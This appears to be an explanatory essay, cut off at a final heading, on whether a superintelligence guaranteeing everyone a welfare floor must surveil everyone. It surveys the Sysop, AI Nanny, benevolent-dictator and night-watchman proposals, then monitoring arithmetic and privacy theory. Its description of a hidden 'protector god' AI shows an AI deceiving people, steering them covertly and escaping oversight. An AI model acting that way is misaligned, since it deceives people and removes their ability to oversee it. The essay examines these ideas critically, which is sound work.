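# What it would cost in privacy and liberty for a superintelligence to guarantee everyone a minimum of welfare

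## Welfare floors and the machines proposed to uphold them

A welfare floor is a minimum level of welfare, resources or protection below which nobody is supposed to fall. Minimum incomes, public hospitals and laws against assault are all attempts at one, but they all miss people, because some never apply for what they are due and others are in trouble without anybody noticing. Since at least 2001, a few writers on artificial intelligence have asked whether a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans in almost every kind of thinking, could maintain a floor that misses nobody. They usually also want the superintelligence to leave people above the floor free to live as they choose.

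A guarantee is a commitment that holds in every case or nearly every case, unlike an effort to improve the average. A world government that cut hunger to one person in a thousand would have done very well by ordinary standards, but with eight billion people alive, eight million would still be hungry. If it had guaranteed everyone food, it would have broken that guarantee to each of them. A shortfall is any case in which someone is below the floor, whatever the cause. The guarantor is whoever undertakes to keep everyone above the floor, which here means a superintelligent AI or an institution that runs one.

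Floors have lately turned up in the mathematics of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act on human wishes and values. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, represent what person $n$ cares about as a list of numbers $\theta_n$, and the combined effect of an AI model's choices as another list $\psi$. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up gives $\theta_n \cdot \psi$, the welfare that person $n$ gets from the model, compared with a model that picks between options at random. With $w_n$ as the weight on each person and $b$ as the floor, the designer's problem is then to

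$$\text{maximise } \sum_n w_n\,(\theta_n \cdot \psi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta_n \cdot \psi \ge b \ \text{ for every } n.$$

A floor of zero is always achievable, because a model that tosses a coin gives everybody exactly zero. A positive floor may not be, because if two people want exactly opposite things, any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. The condition also applies to each person individually, so the designer needs a separate $\theta_n$ for everyone; the average can be high while someone is far below $b$. Welfare in this model covers only the effects of the AI's own decisions, so a person whom the AI treats perfectly could still be starving for an unrelated reason. The older proposals for a superintelligence are much more ambitious, because they also make it responsible for harm it did not cause.

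### What a floor can promise

The term "welfare floor" covers different promises. One is protection from being killed, beaten or enslaved by others, which requires the guarantor to know who is about to harm whom. Another is a share of resources, such as money, food or energy, which requires knowing who exists and whether each person's share has arrived. The most demanding is a certain level of wellbeing, which requires knowing how each person's life is going, including their health and state of mind.

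A woman might receive a generous allowance and face no threats, yet be so severely depressed that she has not left her bed for a month. A guarantor of resources or protection has kept its promise to her, but a guarantor of wellbeing has not, and it will never find out if it looks only at bank transfers and police reports. If she were instead cheerful by temperament but locked in the house by her brother, her allowance would still arrive, so the guarantor would have kept a promise of resources but not one of protection.

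Some recent writing uses "floor" for limits on the machine instead. *Position* (2026) describes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules for an AI's own conduct, with room for many different values above it. Both kinds of floor set a minimum, but checking this one means inspecting the AI, while checking a welfare floor means finding out about people.

### The Sysop Scenario

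Designers paired protection with monitoring from early on. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) described how one might build a superintelligence that benefits people. He gave one short summary of the goal as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". This is a high welfare floor, but the word "involuntary" leaves people free to suffer or stay ignorant if they want to.

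Yudkowsky arrived at the idea of the Sysop through Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most of humanity has become software and lives in self-governing communities called polises, each on its own computer. He complained that Egan never explains why everyone is at peace. If every new superintelligence founds its own polis with its own idea of the good, most will be harmless, but eventually one will be an aggressor and absorb everyone who is not already protected by a superintelligence. If defences are perfect, a cruel polis could torture its inhabitants and nobody could get in to stop it.

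He thought it likely that a benevolent superintelligence would install one underlying operating system, the Sysop (old computer slang for "system operator"), for the Solar System and later for all of human space. He called it "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". The Sysop would do whatever the inhabitants asked, including making them superintelligent, unless the request broke a short set of citizenship rules. It would refuse to kill someone, to give the asker more than their share of the Solar System's resources, or to upload another person into a computer against their will. Everyone alive at the start could either live as software with a six-billionth share of the Solar System or stay on Earth. He also sketched a minimum of computing power for each new citizen. Within the rules, individual volition would be "probably the dominant force", something like gravity in the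 present universe.

Yudkowsky expected the Sysop to keep a presence on Earth too, "utterly unobtrusive, one hopes", even among people who stayed there and wanted nothing to do with the new world. It would prevent anyone from attacking the other refugees or creating an AI to torment on a home computer. To do this, the Sysop would check what ran on people's private machines, even if they had turned down the world it managed.

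Yudkowsky saw that some readers would hate this, and a footnote describes how the system could go almost unnoticed by people who dislike interference. Their own share of matter would obey them in everything, and they would get an "illegal operation" error only if they began making it into a laser to fire at a neighbour's home. He admitted that the picture sounded like a child's fantasy, but his point was that "omnipotence does not imply meddlesomeness, or intrusiveness". This is quite a good reply to people who fear constant meddling. It is a much weaker reply to people who object to being observed, because the system can show the error at the right moment only if it already knows what the matter is turning into and where it points.

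Yudkowsky regarded the scenario as a prediction of what a benevolent AI would choose given the facts, not as something programmers should impose. If no single entity could be trusted with power, he thought the AI should choose several independent civilisations instead. He did not expect that result, because he believed power corrupts humans as a result of how they evolved, and a designed mind need not share that trait.

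Yudkowsky soon changed his position. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that the AI should first work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and then act on that. He still liked the idea of universal background rules, few enough for anyone to learn, but he left them out of the initial design because they were only his guesses. He also warned against an AI whose makers had listed a few moral principles and left out the rest, so that it "kept us from harm at the cost of our liberty". By 2008, in the blog post *What I Think, If Not Why*, he imagined a superintelligence that would set up better rules, fade into the background "silent as the laws of Nature once were", and vanish once nobody needed it. He added that he had no right to program that preference in. The economist Robin Hanson commented on the post that many people would see the attempt to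 build such an AI as an act of war against them, however fairly it weighed their wishes.

He now urges a worldwide ban on superintelligence, according to *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blog post by someone who heard him present the Sysop in about 2001.

### The AI Nanny

The Sysop Scenario leaves surveillance mostly implicit, but *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) explicitly lists it as a component. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, imagined a system only somewhat more intelligent than humans that would keep the world stable for up to 200 years while people worked out how to create something greater safely. It would be connected to "powerful worldwide surveillance systems, online and in the physical world", control a huge number of robots, and be linked to home automation, factories and self-driving cars. Its built-in goals would include helping to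 abolish disease, involuntary death and the practical scarcity of food, water, housing and computers.

So one machine would watch everyone and also make sure that nobody went without. Goertzel argues that surveillance is needed because small groups can do more and more damage with less and less money and skill, humans are losing the ability to keep track of them, and nobody can halt technological progress altogether. He never argues that providing for people depends on watching them, and he lists the end of scarcity as a goal without explaining how the AI would find out who was hungry. But the article does show how naturally the two go together in a designer's mind, since feeding people looks like a small addition once a system can see everything and has robots everywhere.

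Besides the time limit, Goertzel gave the Nanny a strong inhibition against any action that "a strong majority of humans would oppose" if they knew of it beforehand, and an instruction to stay open to the suggestion that it had misunderstood its goals. The inhibition wouldn't protect a person whose home most other people are content to have the AI monitor.

Goertzel went through a long series of complaints, but none was specifically about privacy. On surveillance, he considered only the complaint that the technology would be too hard to build. He answered that it was advancing fast anyway, and pointed to David Brin's book *The Transparent Society*, on a future in which everybody can see what everybody else is doing. The complaint closest to privacy was that the whole idea is odious. He agreed that it is, as government is, but could see no realistic alternative that was less so.

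He only half held this view when he published it. He wrote that the idea irritated him and that he loved freedom, and he said outright that the article was not a call to build what it described. He wanted people to analyse the idea seriously and look for something better.

### Rulers, hidden guardians and night watchmen

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) examined a range of possible futures with advanced AI. In two of them a superintelligence looks after people, though he recommends neither. Conn (2017) included both in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, a summary of twelve possible futures written for the Future of Life Institute for public discussion.

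In Tegmark's "benevolent dictator" scenario, everybody knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve. The AI flawlessly meets basic needs, including food, shelter and safety. People can move between sectors that offer different ways of life, but they may not build weapons or a rival superintelligence, and the AI limits how many children they have. Tegmark discusses the discontented at length. Some long for more freedom to shape their society but keep quiet because challenging the AI would be suicidal. Others have everything they ask for but find their lives pointless.

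The "protector god" is an AI that monitors all human activity closely but stays hidden. It steers events with small nudges that look like luck, so people still feel in charge and many doubt that it exists. Tegmark likens it to Goertzel's Nanny, apart from the hiding. The AI must let some preventable suffering happen, or people would notice the pattern. It therefore doesn't guarantee a minimum of welfare, which makes it a poor choice for anyone who accepts surveillance for the sake of that guarantee.

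Tegmark also describes a society without superintelligence, taken from Marshall Brain's novel *Manna*, in which everyone receives a comfortable basic income to spend as they wish. Even there, computers monitor what people see and hear through neural implants, and take over the body of anyone who seems about to commit a crime. These measures serve the society's promise of protection and aren't needed to provide the income.

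A more recent proposal is much narrower. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025), Eric Neyman, who works on AI alignment, described a superintelligence that would only keep the peace between nations and prevent catastrophes such as engineered plagues. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's night-watchman state, a government that protects people from violence and theft and does almost nothing else. Neyman presents the plan as his thinking after a week on the question. It would leave single murders to ordinary police and would not provide anyone with an income. It would still require what he calls "minimally intrusive surveillance", because the machine must observe the world in enough detail to do its job. He thinks an army on the move would be easy to spot and a bioterrorist a little harder. The plan plausibly needs less surveillance than a welfare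 guarantee, but it would not address most welfare shortfalls, including those caused by poverty or illness.

Liberals, who put individual liberty first, object that a guarantor can keep everyone above a floor only if it knows everyone's condition and has the power to step in. That knowledge and power take away some of people's privacy and freedom, however kind the guarantor is and however seldom it acts.

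## Why a guarantee seems to need monitoring and power

Written out in steps, the liberal objection runs as follows:

1. A guarantee covers every case, or nearly every case.
2. Some shortfalls do not announce themselves.
3. So the guarantor must know each person's condition.
4. That knowledge is useless without the power to correct what is wrong.
5. Holding such knowledge and power over everyone costs people privacy and freedom, even if the guarantor never uses the power.

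If all five premises are true, guaranteeing a minimum of welfare reduces everyone's privacy and liberty, including that of people who would never have fallen below the minimum. Anyone who wants the guarantee without this loss has to deny a premise. Four replies are meant to do this: guarantees that people choose to join, a guaranteed right to leave, resources given without checks, and inspection that discloses almost nothing.

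### How well the premises hold up

A guarantee by definition covers nearly every case, so the only way to avoid that requirement is to promise less, and how much less is a moral choice. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) asks what it would take to protect civilisation from inventions that make mass destruction easy. His answer depends on how much failure the world can stand. He thinks it tolerable for a few polluters to escape when many are slowly warming the planet, because the damage builds up gradually and governments can hold polluters to account afterwards. But if a single misuse of biotechnology could kill billions, he wants states to prevent it with "virtually perfect reliability". One person whom the guarantee misses is much more like one polluter than one such misuse in their effect on the world. The case for a guarantee therefore has to rest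 on what is owed to that person. Someone who cares only about total welfare can settle for a good welfare state with far less monitoring.

Guarantees that people choose to join limit the promise in another way. They cover every case among members, who have accepted the monitoring, but offer nothing to anyone else.

Some shortfalls go unreported. A baby cannot report neglect, a man lying unconscious on his kitchen floor cannot phone anybody, and a depressed woman who stays in bed may not think she deserves help. Sometimes the person responsible hides the problem, like a brother who locks his sister in the house. But most people in trouble can say so, and a guarantor could give everyone an alarm button with almost no loss of privacy. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how many shortfalls go unreported. Relying on a guaranteed right to leave means betting that few need to, because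 people whose community treats them badly will reveal it by leaving.

The fact that shortfalls can go unreported is a weaker reason for the guarantor to know everyone's condition than it seems, partly because it may not need to check very often. Starvation takes weeks, so a monthly visit would catch most people who were running out of food. The same visit would be useless against a stroke, which can kill within hours, or a strangling, which takes minutes. A promise of resources might therefore require only a brief, occasional check on each person, while a promise of protection requires almost constant observation.

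A guarantor can also prevent shortfalls without learning who would have suffered them. Clean water, for example, protects people from cholera without officials needing to know their names. But unless prevention reduces cases to almost none, the guarantor still has to find the remaining ones.

Giving resources without checks avoids the step, because the guarantor promises only that the money or food will arrive and needs only a list of people and deliveries to confirm it.

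All four replies are consistent with the claim that knowledge is useless without power. But the power can be quite mild. Most people who are merely poor will take the money, and offering a hungry person food overrides nobody's wishes. The guarantor needs force only when somebody stands in the way, such as an attacker, a negligent parent, or the person it is trying to help. One party can also watch while another rescues. Neyman's night-watchman, for instance, would leave single murders to the ordinary police. But if the police don't come, the guarantee fails unless the guarantor can step in itself, so the guarantor needs some power of last resort.

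The argument depends mostly on the claim that people lose privacy and liberty as soon as someone holds knowledge about them and power over them, even if neither is used. The libertarian Cato Institute makes a version of this claim in a reply to someone who favours cameras to suppress crime. It argues that a camera sharp enough to protect a man's house from burglars would also let its operators log his parcels, see when he walks the dog and note when his children leave for school. He would lose that privacy even if no burglar ever came.

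In this example, officials can look at the pictures. It is harder to say whether people lose any privacy to a machine that looks and tells nobody, or whether a kind protector's unused power makes them unfree. One objection to the part of the claim about knowledge relies on limited-disclosure inspection, in which an inspector examines everything but reports only a fixed, narrow answer, such as whether someone is below the floor.

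### Nozick and the basketball player

The worry that a fixed outcome needs constant attention predates plans for a superintelligence. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick, who defended a minimal state, wrote that no society could keep a chosen distribution of wealth in place "without continuous interference with people's lives".

His example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains it, starts from whatever distribution the reader considers fair. A million basketball fans each pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play. He is now $250,000 richer and the fair distribution is gone, although nobody did anything wrong. To restore it, the state must take some of the money from him, and once it does, people will start spending and giving again. Nozick asked how a series of just steps could turn a just distribution into an unjust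 one. The philosopher Hillel Steiner put the complaint more sharply, saying that theories of this kind "create rights to interfere with the rights that they have created".

A welfare floor is much less fragile than equality. No fan goes hungry for want of 25 cents, so Chamberlain can keep his fortune without anyone falling below the floor. But someone can fall below it by gambling away the rent or giving their savings to a cult. The guarantor can either top them up at other people's expense or stop them from spending the money. If it tops them up and they gamble again, it has to do the same next month. Nozick's point still applies, but to a few people's choices rather than to nearly every purchase in the economy.

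John Rawls, whose theory of justice was Nozick's main target, replied that the interference need not be continuous. On his view, principles of justice govern the design of taxes, benefits and regulations, and people are entitled to whatever they earn over a lifetime under those rules. Rawls wrote that taxes and restrictions "are all in principle foreseeable". If Chamberlain knew the tax rate before he played, the tax collector takes nothing that he was entitled to keep.

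The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply Nozick could make. People's needs, skills and opportunities change unpredictably, so a state that wants to keep doing the most it can for the worst off has to keep changing the rules. Each change is likely to upset some expectations the old rules created. Rawls accepted that such adjustments "are always necessary". The reply has force against Rawls's principle, which requires the state to raise the lowest incomes as far as possible. It has less force against a guaranteed minimum, because a rule that tops up anyone who falls below a fixed level can stay the same for decades while the people who need it change.

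Rawls's reply therefore works fairly well for limiting interference when the floor is one of money, but it doesn't remove the state's need for information about people. A state that taxes income, however predictably, has to find out what people earn, and a state that tops up the poor has to find out who they are. Predictable rules also cannot help with shortfalls that have nothing to do with money, such as that of the sister in the locked house.

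Even Nozick's minimal state would monitor some people. In his account, one protection agency comes to dominate a territory and suppresses rivals whose methods put its clients at too much risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that the dominant agency may know a rival is well behaved because it monitors that rival. But the agency monitors people who use force, and a welfare guarantor would have to do far more monitoring than that.

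### How many people the guarantor has to watch

Let $p$ be the base rate, meaning the share of people who would be below the floor if the guarantor did nothing. Coverage $c$ is the share of people whose condition the guarantor can observe. The detection rate $s$ is the share of shortfalls among those people that it recognises, and the correction rate $r$ is the share of recognised shortfalls that it puts right. The guarantor helps someone only if it observes them, recognises the problem and fixes it, so the share of the population left below the floor is

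$$p \times (1 - c \times s \times r).$$

In an invented world of 8 billion people, 2% (160 million) would fall below the floor without help. The guarantor promises to leave at most 0.1% (8 million) below it, so it must rescue 95% of the 160 million. It recognises 99% of the shortfalls it can observe and corrects 99% of those. If $c$ is the share of people it monitors, $c \times 0.99 \times 0.99$ must be at least 0.95, so it must monitor about 97% of people. Halving the number of shortfalls would require monitoring only 51%. In this example, the main extra requirement of the guarantee is monitoring another 3.7 billion people.

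Even if prevention, such as better medicine and safer streets, halved the base rate to 1%, the guarantor would still need coverage of about 92%.

The guarantor will also raise false alarms about people who are fine. If it does so for 1% of them, it will produce about 76 million false alarms alongside 154 million true ones, so a third of its alarms will be wrong. Each false alarm could bring a stranger to someone's door, or lead to something worse if the guarantor suspects a crime.

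The ratio of false alarms to true ones gets much worse when shortfalls are rare. If the base rate is 0.1%, the same detector raises about ten false alarms for every true one. (The promise would also have to be stricter, since the shortfall rate is already 0.1% before the guarantor intervenes.) Observing fewer people doesn't change the ratio, because it reduces both kinds of alarm in the same proportion. To get down to one false alarm for each true one, the guarantor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, ten times better than before. So as shortfalls become rarer, a larger share of the guarantor's interventions will be mistakes, unless its judgement improves at the same pace.

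Watching everyone may still not be enough. Suppose the guarantor recognises only 95% of the shortfalls it observes and corrects 98% of those, which would be an extraordinary record for any human agency. Even if it watches everyone, it leaves 0.14% of people, or 11 million, below the floor and breaks its promise. Since it has no one else to monitor, it can only do better by examining people more closely or intervening more forcefully.

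It could also check each person twice. If the second check is independent of the first, a detection rate of 95% rises to 99.75%, and coverage of 97% is enough again. But two checks produce nearly twice as many false alarms, and the checks probably won't be independent, because a system that mistakes quiet misery for contentment once is likely to do so again.

The calculation so far assumes that nobody asks for help. Suppose instead that four out of five people in trouble press an alarm button, and the guarantor corrects 99% of the cases it hears about. That leaves 32 million of the original 160 million who don't ask. The guarantor would still have to observe about 81% of the population to find enough of them, since it can't tell in advance who they will be. It could stop watching altogether only once about 96% of people in trouble asked for help. This is perhaps the most hopeful result in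 the calculation, since the guarantor could try to raise the share who ask by making help easy to request and safe to accept. But 96% would be hard to reach, because the guarantee includes infants, captives and people with dementia, who may be unable to ask.

### When the people most at risk are the hardest to see

People outside the guarantor's view may well be more likely than others to need help, but the formula treats them as a random sample of humanity. A violent husband has reason to keep sensors out of the house, a trafficker moves people without papers, and illness can make someone withdraw from everybody who might notice it.

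Suppose the guarantor observes 97% of people as before, but the 240 million it cannot see have a 10% chance of being below the floor, five times the average. They account for 24 million of the 160 million shortfalls. Even if the guarantor does as well as before with everyone else, about 27 million people remain below the floor, more than three times as many as its promise allows. To keep the promise, it would have to raise coverage to about 99.4%. The last few per cent would consist largely of people who are avoiding the guarantor or whose abusers are avoiding it, so reaching them would take the most intrusive monitoring.

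Good predictions of risk could spare many people from close attention. If the guarantor knew that 97% of shortfalls would occur among half the population, it could leave the other half alone. But to sort people into the two halves, it has to know something about all of them. It would also have to be right that only 3% of shortfalls would occur in the supposedly safe half.

### Deterring people without watching them all

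The main exception to this arithmetic comes from the economics of crime. Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), assumed that a person commits an offence if they expect to do better from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. If $q$ is the probability of being caught and punished, $f$ the penalty and $g$ the gain, someone who is indifferent to risk will obey the law when

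$$q \times f > g.$$

If inspectors catch half of all offenders, a fine above $2,000 should deter a man who could gain $1,000 by withholding his workers' wages. If they catch one in a hundred, the fine must exceed $100,000 to have the same effect. *Law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) explains that because detection costs money and a fine only transfers it, a state whose fines are below the maximum can save money by raising them and catching fewer people, without weakening deterrence. A guarantor could protect workers this way with a few random inspections and no cameras in workshops.

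This result is powerful, but it has limits. A $100,000 fine can take only $3,000 from an offender who owns $3,000, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing that much will not outweigh a gain of $1,000. The state can imprison such people instead, but prisons are expensive and prisoners suffer. Very heavy penalties for every crime also remove the reason to stop at a lesser one. A kidnapper who already faces the maximum penalty has nothing more to lose by killing the victim.

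Mistakes weaken deterrence from both sides. Let $a$ be the chance that a court acquits a guilty person whom inspectors have caught, and $b$ the chance that it convicts an innocent one. A person who breaks the law expects to pay $q(1-a)f$, and a person who keeps it expects to pay $qbf$. What deters is the difference between them, so the condition becomes

$$(1 - a - b) \times q \times f > g.$$

If both error rates are 10%, the same checks and fines can deter gains only 80% as large as they could without errors. When penalties are enormous, each mistaken conviction is also a disaster for an innocent person, and a guarantor of welfare would have to count that as its own failure.

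Becker also noted that judges commonly believe the chance of conviction matters more to offenders than the severity of punishment. In his model, this implies that offenders like risk. If they do, crime will rise when a guarantor makes checks ten times rarer and fines ten times heavier.

Enforcement economists also have a different aim from a guarantor. They look for the policy with the best total, counting the harm from offences, the offenders' gains and the cost of catching people. For fines, Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the best policy catches too few people to deter every harmful act, because preventing the last of them would cost more than it is worth. This is sensible for parking, but it means knowingly accepting some victims, which a guarantor has promised not to do.

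Penalties cannot deter a stroke, a failed harvest or a depression. Suppose that in the invented world 30% of shortfalls are deliberate, and that rare checks with heavy penalties prevent 90% of those. The number of people needing rescue would fall from 160 million to about 117 million, but the guarantor would still need coverage of about 95%, instead of 97%. Deterrence might make a large difference to a guarantor that promised only protection from violence and theft, but it barely reduces the monitoring needed by one that also promises health or wellbeing.

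Deterrence also reduces monitoring by relying more on power. A guarantor that checks one household in a hundred and punishes offenders severely knows less about people than one that watches everybody, but people have to fear it more. Relying on deterrence would therefore do little for people who object to the guarantor's power.

### What it costs to watch everyone

For most of history, watching everyone was impossible, so nobody needed a philosophical argument against it. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the US Supreme Court ruled on a case in which police had tracked a suspect's car for 28 days with a GPS device. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following someone for a month took a large team and several vehicles, so police rarely did it.

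*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates what it cost federal agents to follow one suspect around the clock, based on salaries, running costs and phone companies' fees from around 2014.

| Method | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---:|---:|
| Five agents on foot, unseen | $250 | $168,000 |
| Five cars, unseen | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
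| GPS device on the suspect's car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from the cheapest carrier | $0.04 | $30 |

The cheapest phone tracking costs about 6,000 times less than following someone with five cars. The older methods could never have covered a population at any price, because keeping five agents on duty day and night takes about 17 full-time agents, each working a 50-hour week, for every person followed. Bankston and Soltani proposed that American courts treat a tracking method as a breach of people's reasonable expectations of privacy if it is at least ten times cheaper than the one it replaces. This rule would provide legal protection where the practical barrier to tracking had fallen.

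Their figures are now out of date, and they leave out the cost of equipment and, more importantly, of reviewing what the trackers collect. A list of everywhere a woman went last month does not show whether she is safe. Someone has to interpret it, and if paid staff do this, watching everybody is still unaffordable.

AI removes much of that cost. Bostrom imagined a "freedom tag" that everyone wears around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI classifies what the wearer is doing, and a human officer looks at the feed only if something seems suspicious. He wrote that if this fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone in the world continuously would cost less than 1% of world GDP. At that price, he thought, the tag would plausibly save money, because it would nearly eliminate many kinds of crime. He did not estimate what the tag would cost or give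 an overall verdict on whether anyone should build it. The tag is meant to stop people from preparing mass destruction, but a device that can recognise someone assembling a weapon could presumably also recognise someone who has fallen down the stairs and needs help.

A guarantor could learn a great deal about how people are doing from their speech alone, which is much cheaper to process than video. Suppose the average person says 16,000 words a day, or about 21,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process). At ten cents per million tokens, roughly the price of reading text with the cheapest commercial models in 2025, processing one person's speech for a day would cost about a fifth of a cent. Processing everything that 8 billion people say would cost about $17 million a day, or $6 billion a year, which is 78 cents per person.

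The conclusion does not depend much on the exact price. If the model also reread each person's previous 30 days every night, to notice whether they were getting worse, the total would rise to about $24 per person per year. A single daily reading would cost less than Bostrom's $140 at any price under $18 per million tokens. These figures exclude the microphones, the transcription and the model's written output, but they are still far below the $275 an hour that it once cost to find out where one man was driving.

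Responding to alarms is likely to cost more than reading. If each of the 76 million false alarms in the invented world led to a $200 visit, the visits would cost about $15 billion. A guarantor with a large supply of robots could presumably lower that cost too. The practical protection that Alito described has therefore largely gone, and a guarantor will watch everyone unless the law forbids it or its builders decided against it.

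## Whether being watched by a machine is a loss of privacy

The guarantor's AI might read everything that everyone writes for decades without showing any of it to a human. Whether this reduces anyone's privacy depends on what it means to lose privacy. If people lose privacy only when another person sees what the AI has learned, part of the liberal objection fails.

### Control and access

On the control account of privacy, you lose privacy when you lose control over who can get at information about you, while on the access account you lose it only when someone actually takes the information in. In ordinary life the two kinds of loss usually occur together, because people who get hold of a secret tend to look at it. But in 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart were collecting phone and internet records in bulk. On the control account,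 the agencies had invaded the privacy of whole populations, but on the access account they had invaded only the privacy of people whose records an analyst opened.

The philosopher Kevin Macnish defends the access account in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World* (2018). He imagines leaving his diary in a café and returning half an hour later to find it on a stranger's table. She has kept it shut and guarded it from everyone else. Macnish thinks he has lost no privacy, even though he had no control over the diary while he was away. In another version, the stranger hasn't read the diary but pretends she has, and demands £100,000 to keep quiet. He still hasn't lost any privacy, but he is worse off than if she had read it out of curiosity and done nothing. Macnish concludes that losing control can do more harm than losing privacy.

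Julie Inness, a leading defender of the control account, has a good counterexample. A woman who hides under her bed from a peeping Tom would say that he was invading her privacy, not merely threatening to. Macnish replies that the man did look into a private room, but that forcing her to hide is a separate wrong. The dispute matters less for a guarantor that watches everywhere, because no one could hide from it.

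Someone who thinks privacy is a matter of control can also accept Macnish's verdict on the diary. They can say that you keep your privacy as long as any information that reaches others does so because you chose to pass it on, even if you lack the power to stop them from getting it. While the diary stays shut, its owner can still be the one who reveals its contents. If he asks the stranger to read a page, he loses no privacy on this view, whereas Macnish would say that he gives some up. This view helps defend a guarantor that people have asked to look after them, but not one that reads everybody's messages uninvited, unless an AI is not the kind of thing that information can reach.

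### Posner's argument and the machine that understands

In December 2005, President George W. Bush admitted that he had ordered the NSA to listen in on communications without court orders. Richard Posner, then a US federal judge, defended mass electronic surveillance in the Washington Post. He wrote that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy" (quoted on the blog TeachPrivacy), because a computer is not a sentient being. He added that letting computers sift the data keeps intelligence officers from reading most of it.

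Macnish later gave a different reason. *AI Technologies, Privacy, and Security* (Elliott and Soifer, 2022) explains that he holds that the observer must be capable of "semantic understanding", or roughly, of grasping what the information means. A system without understanding cannot diminish anyone's privacy by itself, although it makes a human more likely to do so. Elliott and Soifer agree, and compare such a system to a neighbour's cat, which makes some people a little self-conscious but doesn't threaten their privacy as its owner would. In 2022, they thought that AI systems were more like the cat than its owner.

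The defence that a machine doesn't understand what it sees seems to fail for a superintelligence, which can understand a love letter at least as well as the person who received it. The guarantor needs that ability because noticing unreported shortfalls often takes understanding. A keyword filter will flag "I'm starving" from a man who is late for lunch, and miss a woman who writes every day for a month that she is fine, just tired. The better the guarantor is at finding people who need help, the weaker this defence becomes.

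In *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?* (2009), the philosopher Vincent Müller argued that a machine that understands what it reads breaches privacy itself, while one that doesn't needs a human to finish the analysis, and that human breaches privacy. He supported the second claim with evidence from counterterrorism, where automated searches flag so many innocent people that the results are useless until an investigator looks at them. A US list of terrorism suspects then contained more than 200,000 people, and he thought nearly all of them must be innocent.

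That half of the dilemma doesn't hold for a superintelligence, which could check its own alarms without a human investigator. But a machine that can do that can presumably also understand what it reads, so Müller's conclusion still holds for the guarantor even though one of his premises does not.

### Ways to resist the conclusion

One reply is that no computer ever understands anything. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a program only manipulates symbols, however sensible its answers look. If he is right, the superintelligence would not understand what it saw, whatever it achieved, and being watched by it would be no more a loss of privacy than being watched by a cat.

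In *Schrödinger's Robot*, the legal scholar Ian Kerr (2019) gives a reason to think that this wouldn't matter. Kerr starts from some philosophers' view that you have privacy about a fact, with respect to an observer, if and only if the observer does not know it. Kerr then lowers the standard for losing privacy from knowledge to true belief that comes from a reliable process. The observer needn't be able to explain the process, just as a cat can recognise birds without knowing how eyesight works.

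Kerr gives the example of a woman who buys cocoa-butter lotion, a large bag, and zinc and magnesium supplements. The American retailer Target used an algorithm to infer from purchases like these that a customer was pregnant. If a cashier had worked it out, most people would say the customer had lost some privacy. Kerr sees no reason to treat the algorithm differently, especially as it can act on its inference without any human knowing.

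Kerr's test may be too easy to pass. He excludes thermometers because they lack the relevant concepts, but he thinks Xavier, a 1990s robot that estimated its own position in a corridor, already formed beliefs reliably. It seems odd to say that such a robot takes away someone's privacy by working out where they are standing. But a guarantor that can tell grief from depression is far from a borderline case.

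A more promising reply is based on Posner's point about sentience. A superintelligence might understand everything and feel nothing, so there would be nobody to feel embarrassed in front of. Elliott and Soifer offer the best support for this reply. They think privacy matters mainly because people care how others see them. A man who wants to seem witty chooses what to say and what to hide, and if nobody laughs, he may learn that he isn't witty. An AI that forms no opinion of him doesn't interfere with this process.

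This reply depends on whether the AI is conscious, which nobody knows how to check. If the guarantor turned out to be conscious, everyone would have lost their privacy years earlier without knowing it. People would also probably talk to a guarantor with so much influence over their lives, and many would care what it thought of them, whether or not it felt anything.

A defender could instead admit the loss but say that it is small, since only one observer learns anything. Kerr's sources treat privacy as a matter of degree: you have less of it when observers know more facts about you or when more observers know them. Suppose each of 200 villagers knows 50 private facts about a man, while a guarantor knows 100,000 and passes on none. Counting each fact once for every observer who knows it gives 10,000 for the village and 100,000 for the machine. Many people would still choose the machine because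 they'd never have to face it socially, while others would choose the village because no one there knows so much about them. It's also unclear whether an AI that runs as a million copies is one observer or a million.

### Information in its proper setting

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, judges a flow of information by whether it follows the norms of its setting, so it avoids the question of what goes on inside the machine. If a patient tells her doctor that she has started drinking again, the doctor may tell a specialist but not her employer, however kind the employer is. *The danger of contextual integrity*, a critique of the theory, lists the five parameters by which it analyses each flow: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the terms on which it passes. People can therefore keep a claim to privacy in public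 places, or after confiding in somebody they trust.

Ambulance services already receive medical details without much controversy, and a guarantor that received only emergency signals might fit the same norms. A guarantor that read everything would combine what a patient told her doctor with what she told her sister and her bank, and no existing norm covers such a recipient.

New norms could develop, and people who grew up with the guarantor might find it as ordinary as an ambulance. If norms alone determined what counts as a loss of privacy, the loss would then disappear simply because people had got used to being watched. Avoiding this result requires judging whether the new norms are good, which brings back the disagreement about whether the guarantee is worth having.

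### Three watchers

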